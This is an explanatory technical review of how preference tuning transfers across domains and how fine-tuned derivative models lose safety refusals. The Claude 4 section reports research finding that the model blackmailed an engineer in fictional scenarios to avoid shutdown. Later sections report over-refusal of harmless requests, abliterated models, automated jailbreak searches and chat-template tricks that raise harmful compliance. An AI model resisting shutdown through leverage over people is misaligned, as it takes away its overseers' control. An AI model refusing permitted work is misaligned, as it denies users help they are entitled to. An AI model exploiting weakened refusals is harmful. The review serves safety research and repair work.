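Karouzos and colleagues tuned models on preference labels from a source domain and measured how well the tuning carried over to a related target domain, for which they had no labels. One test went from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, another from engineering advice to cooking advice, and a third from refusing cybercrime requests to refusing requests about violence and physical harm.

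The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, trained with LoRA from the pretrained checkpoints to isolate the effect of each stage. The results therefore show how newly learned preferences behave on other domains, but give only indirect evidence of what happens to preferences already in an instruct model.

The study compared five preference-tuning methods. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and ORPO combines SFT with a preference term and uses no reference model. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that train the model on its own answers, scored by a reward model.

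Karouzos and colleagues also varied the data. "Source-only" training used source examples for both SFT and preference tuning. Other runs used target examples, or a mixture of source and target, for SFT. In pseudo-labelling, Llama 3.3 70B wrote answers to the target prompts, and the researchers marked these as better than the original human ones. GPT-5-nano compared each trained model's answers with human-written references. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won.

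The table gives the summarisation results for Llama. Semantic diversity measures how much 16 summaries of the same news article differ in meaning, where 0 is no difference.

| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Semantic diversity, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained checkpoint) | 45.0 | 16.0 | – |
| SFT, source-only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
| SFT, source and target mixed | 61.6 | 57.3 | 0.31 |
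| DPO, source-only | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| PPO, source-only | 44.3 | 59.7 | 0.21 |
| GRPO, source-only | 62.6 | 58.8 | 0.35 |
| SFT, pseudo-labelled | 95.7 | 83.4 | 0.07 |
| DPO, pseudo-labelled | 95.8 | 78.5 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, pseudo-labelled | 87.2 | 80.2 | 0.25 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises, because its win rate drops by 32 points from Reddit to news, while GRPO's drops by less than 4. However, DPO, PPO and GRPO all scored between 58 and 60 on news when trained only on Reddit. GRPO's drop is small mainly because it gained so little on Reddit. These results give little reason to choose one of the three over another for someone who cares only about news.

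Pseudo-labelling worked best on news. A control experiment tested whether this was just the effect of a strong teacher by having the same 70-billion-parameter model write Reddit summaries instead. DPO scored 62.9 on news when trained on those summaries and 78.5 when trained on the news summaries, so most of the benefit came from having target-domain material. A small amount was enough, since SFT on a tenth of the synthetic data scored 83.7.

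The win rate may overstate the gain. In a sample of news pairs, the judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred the teacher's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time, so a high win rate partly reflects how closely the student's writing had come to resemble a large Llama's. The researchers compared the judge with people only on the advice task, where the judge and people agreed 62–80% of the time.

The domains seemed to make almost no difference on that task, again partly because of how the judge scored answers. Models tuned on engineering advice described roasting a turkey as a problem of heat and fat management, and the judge still rated the answers as helpful. When the researchers prompted the judge to penalise answers in the wrong professional style, the source-only models' scores fell by 3 to 4 points. A firm that evaluates a legal or medical model with a general-purpose judge could easily miss the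 same kind of fault.

The safety results are weaker evidence about transfer, because training on the cybercrime labels often did little even for cybercrime. Llama tuned with GRPO on those labels gave safe responses to 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of violence prompts, compared with 99.8% and 95.6% when trained on pseudo-labels. Olmo gave safe responses to 95.6% of violence prompts after SFT on the teacher's answers, but to only 63.1% after a further round of DPO on the same synthetic data.

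### What the best adaptation cost

Pseudo-labelling made the summaries less varied. The DPO version began its summaries of a food article, a travel article and a football article with "The article discusses" and continued each in much the same way. This template appeared in about 10% of its summaries, compared with 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of the human-written ones.

SFT on the teacher's answers had already reduced diversity to 0.07, and DPO did not lower it further, so the loss came more from the data than from the preference objective. GRPO with the same material kept diversity at 0.25, with a win rate about three points lower than SFT's. The model with the highest diversity, 0.46, beat the human reference on only 36% of news articles, so many of its varied summaries were probably poor, and some of the lost diversity may not have been worth keeping.

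*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), by the same researchers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, measured semantic diversity at each stage of Olmo 3 7B, averaged over 15 tasks. In the Think model, SFT on reasoning from two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained checkpoint's diversity, and DPO removed another 4%. In the Instruct model, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Both models kept just over a third of the original diversity.

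Part of this decline comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, less than 10% of the decline remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval.

Later training can restore some variety. Olmo's Instruct SFT started from the narrowed Think SFT checkpoint, and its broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the same demographic group, for three of the four models. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical match rate for all four was within 10% of the human rate. Smaller datasets could make answers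 more repetitive. One model that started near the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate on one survey before recovering. Choosing a survey option is much simpler than writing a legal memo, but the study started from tuned models like those a fine-tuner would download.

### How a parent anchors later preference tuning

A simple case shows how strongly the penalty for drifting ties a derivative to its parent. Suppose a medical firm's parent refuses a legitimate question about drug doses 90% of the time. The firm gives an answer one more unit of reward than a refusal and sets $\beta=0.5$. Under the preference-tuning objective given earlier, the ideal result satisfies

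$$\frac{P^*(\text{refuse})}{P^*(\text{answer})}=\frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}\times e^{-\Delta r/\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for answering. The parent's odds of refusing are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. Tuning divides them by $e^{2}\approx 7.39$, which leaves 1.22, so the optimum still refuses about 55% of the time. From a parent that refuses 20% of the time, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.034, and the optimum refuses about 3% of the time. The same reward and the same $\beta$ give a usable model in one case and a mostly unhelpful one in the other.

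Only the ratio $\Delta r/\beta$ matters, so doubling the reward gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$:

| Reward gap and $\beta$ | Parent refuses 90% | Parent refuses 50% | Parent refuses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 55% | 12% | 3% |
| 2 and 0.5, or 1 and 0.25 | 14% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.04% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Karouzos and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, and at that value the anchor has almost no effect in this example. But a low $\beta$ also gives less protection to everything else the fine-tuner wanted to keep, and it lets errors in the reward do more damage.

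SFT on answered questions can remove many of the refusals before later training. If it lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 20% and the firm then uses the new checkpoint as its reference, the optimal refusal rate for the later training is 3%. If the firm keeps the original parent as the reference, the optimum is still 55%, because SFT changes only where that training starts.

The calculation assumes that all refusals earn one reward and all answers another, the penalty applies in full, and training reaches the exact optimum for this prompt. Real runs meet none of these conditions exactly, and training on one prompt also affects behaviour on others. The scale of the reward also depends on the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, a reward gap of 1 means that raters would choose the answer over the refusal about 73% of the time. If every pair favours the answer, no finite gap fits the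 data, and DPO keeps making refusals less likely for as long as training continues.

### Narrow output and later reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a further dependence on the parent, because it can only reward answers that the model actually writes. GRPO and similar methods compare each answer with the average of its group, as in Olmo's last stage. If all $G$ answers in a group get the same mark, right or wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. When each answer has probability $p$ of being right, the chance of a mixed group is

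$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight answers this is 99% when $p$ is one half and 0.8% when $p$ is one in a thousand. Average accuracy can hide the difference. A model that solves every prompt half the time can learn a great deal from this training, but a model with the same 50% average can learn nothing from it if it always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest.

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether narrow SFT data leads to worse results after reinforcement learning. They drew two equal-sized sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. They trained a copy of Olmo 3 7B on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning. On types of puzzle absent from the SFT data, the model trained on varied solutions solved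 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts. Overall, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, while the other model solved 53 that it missed.

This is strong evidence that the choice of SFT data can matter, though the similar solutions came from one dense cluster, which is probably narrower than any dataset most fine-tuners would assemble by accident. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In a separate mathematics comparison before reinforcement learning, varied data gave mixed groups on 35 of 64 prompts, while similar data gave them on 30.

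*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a form of SFT that keeps entropy high, meaning that the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B trained this way improved more slowly early in reinforcement learning than those trained with ordinary SFT, but had better final results.

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of solutions a model produces, which matters to anyone fine-tuning a model that has already been through it. According to the analysis in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), a correct answer gains probability in proportion to how likely it already was, so the gap between common and rare solutions grows. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this narrowing spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. In *The Invisible Leash*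 (2025), reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while SFT on the same dataset reduced it on none. On one of the four, Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model scored 40.8% against 36.0% with a single attempt, but 55.2% against 66.9% with 256.

Several experiments suggest that more variety is not always better. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the pretraining objective for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the lower-entropy versions did better after reinforcement learning. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) compared SFT of a Qwen vision-language model with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's token probabilities. The distilled model had much higher entropy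 and solved 2.0 to 5.2 points more problems within 16 attempts, but after reinforcement learning all the models were within 1.1 points of each other. The distilled model had also trained on 2,101 problems and the SFT models on 807, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

A checkpoint's starting entropy doesn't reliably predict how much it will improve under reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), SFT and distilled checkpoints started with overlapping entropy and similar accuracy, but the distilled ones improved much more.

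Preference tuning before reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do harm. Ettinger and colleagues got better results when they started Olmo 3's reinforcement learning from the DPO checkpoint instead of the SFT one. The 7-billion-parameter Think model had lost about two thirds of its diversity by then, yet reinforcement learning still raised its IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2. *Thomson* (2026) reports that, in repeated sampling from its legal model's checkpoints, DPO raised the best reward obtained at every number of attempts.

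These results conflict less than they seem. What matters is whether the model sometimes writes a good answer to the prompts in question, and entropy and variety of wording are only rough proxies for that. A fine-tuner can measure it directly by sampling eight or sixteen answers to each domain prompt and counting the groups that contain both good and bad answers. The parent that refuses drug-dose questions 90% of the time would still produce at least one answer in 57% of groups of eight. If it refused 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups would contain an answer, and the firm would need to do some SFT first.

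### Alignment training that carried over

Preferences can also fail to carry over when a model works in a new way, such as using tools instead of chatting. The safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In fictional scenarios that gave it tools and a strong goal, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior largely to gaps in the safety training. It compares ways to fill those gaps, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained checkpoints behind them.

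Training on about 10,000 transcripts of the model behaving well in test-like scenarios reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. The best dataset was quite different from the tests, with conversations where a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice without any tools involved. Three million tokens of this matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the responses was essential. Without the step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

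Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about that constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Together these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution training lasted through reinforcement learning. However, the tests cover only a few kinds of scenario.

The Claude models are not open-weight, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same weights. Anthropic could also add documents before chat training and knew what the earlier safety data contained. A fine-tuner with only a tuned checkpoint has neither advantage. Based on the advice dataset, they could inexpensively try training on well-reasoned answers about why a professional rule applies, in addition to examples of following it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so it would be sensible for firms that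 rebrand their parent model to repeat safety tests under the derivative's new name and system prompt.

In a related Anthropic study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave the same alignment fine-tuning to two models that had previously trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. The models adopted different values depending on those documents. A fine-tuner who applies a published preference dataset to a new parent model therefore can't count on getting the published result.

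## Loss of refusals under ordinary fine-tuning, and the evidence from medical models

Developers also use preference tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. People who fine-tune such a model usually hope to keep those refusals without training them again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that the model can lose refusals even when the new training data is harmless.

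They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They trained each model for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of instructions about images. For Llama, they updated all the weights and used the officially recommended settings. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored 5.

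| Training data | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 | – | – |

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) before and after training on each dataset, so a changed prompt can't explain the increase. The percentages count only responses with the worst score, 5, and aren't refusal rates. After training on Alpaca, about five in six of Llama's responses still scored below 5. Deliberately harmful training data does far more damage, even in small amounts.

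Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama less safe. More passes over the data didn't always make it less safe, which Qi and colleagues suspect is because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories.

One precaution is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and both rates were still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

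### Why refusals weaken

Both of those models are old, but the effect also appears in the newer Qwen3 8B. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its safety also collapsed. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which could all be partly right.

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a response that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably continue as an answer. Qi and two of the same co-authors later argued for this view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). If they are right, a small shift in a few probabilities can remove a refusal. Ordinary instruction data could easily produce that shift, because nearly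 every response in it starts by answering.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They examined a medical derivative of Llama 2 7B Chat using its parent's "refusal direction", roughly the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A signal along this direction strongly separated harmful from harmless prompts at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer, but barely separated them four tokens earlier.

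Chhabra and colleagues also measured how strongly one layer wrote along the refusal direction. The signal was about a quarter weaker in the derivative than in the parent, so fine-tuning had weakened the refusal mechanism without removing it. Almost none of the loss came from changed weights in that layer, which means the earlier layers must have been passing it a weaker input.

Wang and colleagues looked at the weights instead. They trained one copy of the model on unsafe answers and another with DPO on safety preferences, then subtracted the original weights from each. This gave a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. For a direction $d$, they measured how far ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights along it after $t$ steps:

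$$p(t)=\left\langle \theta_t-\theta_0,\ \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}\right\rangle$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the starting weights and $\theta_t$ the weights at step $t$. The inner product measures only movement along $d$, so it is zero for a change perpendicular to $d$.

During training on Dolly, the model's movement along the danger direction kept growing, while its movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. At first the weights moved quickly (the projection rose from 0 to about 6), but the safety score, which comes from a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a model tolerates some drift and then fails abruptly. A safety test halfway through training could therefore be falsely reassuring.

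They also pushed the original weights along each direction without any ordinary fine-tuning. Safety fell steadily along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction, which is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour. It is less clear that the drift is specifically about danger. The danger direction came from SFT and the safety direction from DPO, and training on Dolly is also SFT, so part of the shared movement may be what any SFT does to the weights. A direction learned by SFT on safe answers would be a useful comparison for testing this.

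Wang and colleagues use the same idea to score individual training examples. For each example, they calculate the small weight update it would cause, and subtract the update's projection on the safety direction from its projection on the danger direction. They had to scale every update to the same size, because examples with short responses otherwise scored too high. A fine-tuner could use these scores to find risky examples that a filter for toxic text would miss, but would first have to train the two reference copies.

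*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) offers another explanation, called elasticity, in which a model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than alignment. The imbalance is large in a model like Olmo 3, but it alone doesn't show that new training on an unrelated topic pulls a model back. If such training did so by undoing safety training, one might expect negative movement along the safety direction, which Wang and colleagues didn't see. That is only weak evidence against elasticity, since their direction came from new DPO training and not from the developer's original tuning.

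### Medical models and their parents

Medical models are good for studying these effects in released models, because there are many medical derivatives and researchers have compared some of them with their parents. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on Japanese conversations designed to talk a model into violating medical ethics. The conversations are based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, on topics such as informed consent and end-of-life care. In each of 2,345 conversations, the requests became more harmful over three turns.

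Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini score every response from 1 to 10, then averaged the two scores. A score of 9 or 10 means a safe response, and 1 or 2 means the model failed to refuse and gave dangerous or unethical content. Across all the models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third.

Two medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, had Qwen3 parents in the same test:

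| Size | Qwen3 parent | II-Medical derivative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32B | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The larger pair is an especially clean comparison because Alibaba released Qwen3 32B only in tuned form, so the derivative can't have started from a pretrained checkpoint. Language doesn't seem to be the cause of the low scores, since the six medical models in the study did even worse on an equivalent English test.

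However, a drop of 1.10 points doesn't measure how many refusals were lost, because an average of 5 could come from middling responses throughout or from a mix of firm refusals and complete failures. The scorers also differed from people by an average of 1.5 points on 327 responses, about as much as the gaps in the table. Random errors of this size largely cancel over some 7,000 responses per model, but a consistent bias against one model's style would not.

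II-Medical may also have lost more than refusals. Liu and colleagues gave the models 287 questions from Japan's medical licensing examination, and the medical models generally scored below general models of similar size. II-Medical-8B got only 39% right. Specialised training may have damaged the model's Japanese or its medical reasoning. But the test also required answers in JSON, a structured data format, within 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before answering.

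Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, got a more mixed result with a different kind of test. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room, with a list of the people and objects there and 11 skills the robot could use. In each test, the model received one of 270 harmful instructions from nine categories, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm, and could either refuse or reply with robot commands in JSON. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the violation rate is the percentage that did.

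Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found lower violation rates in seven of them. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. The UltraMedical models, derived from Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than the matching Gemma, but the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

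This is evidence that medical training doesn't always weaken refusals, but it doesn't show that the training has no effect. Fourteen pairs from six model families are too few to rule out a moderate average effect, and large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

Some of the pairs are siblings, both tuned from the same pretrained model. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) lists the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B as the starting point for both Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B and Alibaba's instruct model, so Aloe couldn't have lost refusals that Alibaba added to the instruct version. Aloe's higher violation rate instead shows that its developers' tuning produced a less safe model on this test than Alibaba's did.

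Testing with plain harmful requests can also miss weaknesses that adversarial prompts expose. Chhabra and colleagues tested medical, legal and financial derivatives of Llama 2 and medical and financial derivatives of Gemma 2. On 100 plain harmful requests, the three Llama models never complied, the medical Gemma complied once, and the financial Gemma complied 21 times. But an automated search for prompts that defeat refusals succeeded in 31–66% of cases, depending on the model. On harmful requests from each model's own field, success rates ranged from 8% for the financial Llama to 72% for the financial Gemma. The study compared the derivatives before and after a repair, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness the parents already had.

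### An audit of public derivatives

Outside medicine, the changes are just as uneven. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited public derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B on 15 benchmarks. They grouped the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The "safety" score measures resistance to harmful requests, and the "cyber" score measures resistance to requests for help with computer attacks. The third score measures how often the model accepts harmless requests, including some that look suspicious, and the fourth measures general knowledge and reasoning.

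The table shows the change in points from the instruct checkpoint for a selection of models. The first row is Meta's pretrained checkpoint, for comparison.

| Checkpoint | Safety | Cyber | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
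| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Of the 11 derivatives in the full set, eight became less safe and three became safer. All 11 lost general ability, and all four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, a model for calling software functions, had the largest safety gain, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by nearly 30 points. It seems either to refuse more requests of every kind or to answer many in an unexpected way that the judges mistook for refusal.

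Han and Takahashi report that the Llama derivatives lost an average of 4.8 points on cyber, but that average includes the pretrained checkpoint. Without it, the average loss is only 0.6 points.

The pretrained row also allows a rough check on elasticity, the idea that fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretraining behaviour. If this were generally true, the derivatives should resemble that row. Aegis-SFT-DPO does, but the others mostly don't. Aegis may resemble it simply because its makers started from the pretrained checkpoint. Its refusal direction differs a good deal from the instruct model's, which would be consistent with that. Without a reliable record of which checkpoint Aegis was trained from, the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

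No single number here is strong evidence on its own. "Abliterated" is a common label for models edited to remove refusals, but the abliterated model in the table lost only 1.9 points on safety. The other deliberately unsafe model, hh_harmful, lost 2.7. Either those edits did little or the safety score barely measures refusals in models this small. The three judging models all agreed on only 22.4% of responses, and Han and Takahashi found that some responses labeled as successful attacks opened with a refusal.

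The general-ability score has a similar problem. Llama's instruct checkpoint scored 16.9 on it, although one of the two tests is MMLU, where guessing among four options would score about 25. Some of the apparent loss of ability is probably due to models answering in a form the scoring doesn't accept, as Harmon and colleagues found with other fine-tuned models.

Larger models showed a similar pattern. On average, four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B lost 13.4 points on general ability and gained 1.4 on safety, while four derivatives of Qwen3.5 27B lost 8.5 points on general ability and 2.3 on safety.

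Comparing a derivative's weights or activations with its parent's may not reveal whether the derivative is unsafe. Han and Takahashi compared refusal directions and found that they predicted little. Sushi-Coder's direction was nearly identical to its parent's, but the model still lost more than 13 points on both safety and cyber.

### Repairing a derivative after training

Since the parent's refusal mechanism often survives in weakened form, several groups have tried to strengthen it without retraining. SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues developed, takes the refusal direction $u$ from the parent and edits a weight matrix $W$ in the derivative:

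$$W'=W+\alpha\,u\,u^{\top}\,\Pi\,W$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. If the layer's original output for some input is $h=Wx$, the new output is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(u^{\top}\Pi h)\,u$$

The bracket measures how much refusal signal the layer already produces in its "harmful" part. This should be large on a harmful prompt, where the edit boosts it, and near zero on a harmless prompt, where the edit changes little. The edit therefore only amplifies an existing signal, so a derivative that had lost the signal completely would not benefit.

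Chhabra and colleagues report the following success rates for harmful requests in each model's own field:

| Derivative | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The repair raised refusals of harmless instructions by at most 1.3 percentage points and didn't change scores on two medical benchmarks. But the automated prompt search still succeeded in 43% of cases against the legal Llama and 47% against the financial one. Chhabra and colleagues also adjusted the settings for each model, so a fine-tuner would need some test prompts to do the same.

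Han and Takahashi's own method, SDA, makes a similar edit without $\Pi$. They extract the direction once from the parent and apply it to every derivative in the family. They compared SDA with two earlier methods, SafetyLock and RESTA, on their Llama set. SafetyLock pushes the model's activations in a safer direction each time the model runs. RESTA adds to the model's weights the difference between the parent's weights and those of a copy that has lost its refusals.

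| Average of eight Llama checkpoints | Safety | Cyber | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct parent | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| No repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

SafetyLock, SDA and RESTA all brought average safety back above the parent's level, but none recovered general ability. SafetyLock reduced it further and nearly halved the acceptance of harmless requests. SDA looks best on safety and RESTA on harmless requests, though noise in the judging makes the gap between them hard to trust. SDA also lowered the four-score average for three of the Llama derivatives, including Vikhr-Instruct, which had already been safer than its parent.

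SDA's results depended on which harmless prompts were used to find the direction. The standard version subtracts the model's activations on tests of over-refusal and general knowledge, which apparently pushes the repaired model away from good behaviour on those tests. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, SDA raised Vikhr-Instruct's acceptance of harmless requests by 1.2 points rather than lowering it by 4.8.

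Adding a reminder to the prompt takes much less work but is also much less effective. Nakao and Takemoto told 17 of the least safe models they tested to be responsible and avoid harmful content, both at the start of the prompt and after each instruction. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A firm that tested only harmful requests would have concluded that the reminder worked on this model.

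Further safety training is the remaining option. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) start from a written safety policy. A strong model writes requests that would violate it, and the model in training learns to answer as it would if the policy were in its prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, this cut the average success rate of harmful and adversarial requests from 31.5% to 7.0%. The score for accepting harmless requests fell from 94.4 to 88.8, compared with 81.6 after ordinary SFT on safe answers. Average general ability rose slightly. They also tested medical, legal and financial safety, but on general instruct models. It is an open question whether the method works as well on a derivative whose refusals have already weakened.

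### What a lower safety score can mean

A repair is useful only if weak refusals are the problem. A derivative can also score below its parent because it has lost some general skill or because the test uses a prompt format that doesn't suit the model.

Lost skill can even hide lost refusals. In a test like the robot study, a model has to decide not to refuse and then produce a working plan before it can do harm. If $R$ is the share of harmful instructions it refuses and $C$ is the share of the rest that it manages to carry out, the violation rate is roughly

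$$v=(1-R)\,C$$

Suppose a parent model refuses 60% of harmful instructions and carries out 95% of the rest. Its violation rate is $0.4\times0.95=38\%$. A derivative refuses only 40%, but it makes more JSON errors and so carries out only 60% of the rest. Its violation rate is $0.6\times0.6=36\%$, which makes it look slightly safer than its parent even though it refuses far less. If the JSON problem were fixed and the derivative again carried out 95% of the instructions it didn't refuse, its violation rate would rise to 57%.

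Harmless versions of the same instructions can separate the two effects. Nakao and Takemoto wrote one for each of their 270 instructions, keeping the length and structure as close as possible. If the derivative refuses none of the harmless versions and completes 60% of them, then $C$ is about 0.6, and the derivative attempted about 36% / 0.6 = 60% of the harmful instructions. They used the harmless versions to count explicit refusals. Counting completed tasks as well would show lost skill. The formula is only a guide because the real violation rate also includes partial compliance.

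Lost skill could lower a model's JMedEthicBench score without making its answers more dangerous, because the scoring rules cover the quality and consistency of a response as well as whether the model refuses. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the average score would help distinguish lost skill from weaker safety, as would having someone read a sample of low-scoring responses from both models.

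Prompt format can greatly affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. Instruct models are meant to be prompted with a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each message. In one of Chhabra and colleagues' tests, where an attacker manipulates how the model picks its next token, the same medical Llama complied with 1.4% of harmful requests with the template and 18.4% without it. Anyone who tested the parent with the template and the derivative without it could easily mistake this difference for an effect of medical training.

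The fair format for comparing the two models isn't always obvious. If the fine-tuner trained the derivative with a new template, the parent's template may disadvantage the derivative, and the new one may disadvantage the parent. A model can also follow some format instructions and ignore others. When Tanwar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B to put its reasoning between special markers and give its answer in a set form, it got the answer form right every time but used the markers only 0.55% of the time. The safest approach is to run both models in both formats.

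| Test | Refusals have weakened | Skill has fallen | The format is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading responses to harmful requests | Complete, usable answers | Muddled or partial answers | Stray markers or a badly formed answer |
| Harmless twins | Performance holds up | The model tries and fails | Performance recovers in the other format |
| Both models in both formats | Gap in both | Gap in both | Gap mostly in one |

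Real derivatives may well have more than one of these problems, so the results won't always fit a single column.

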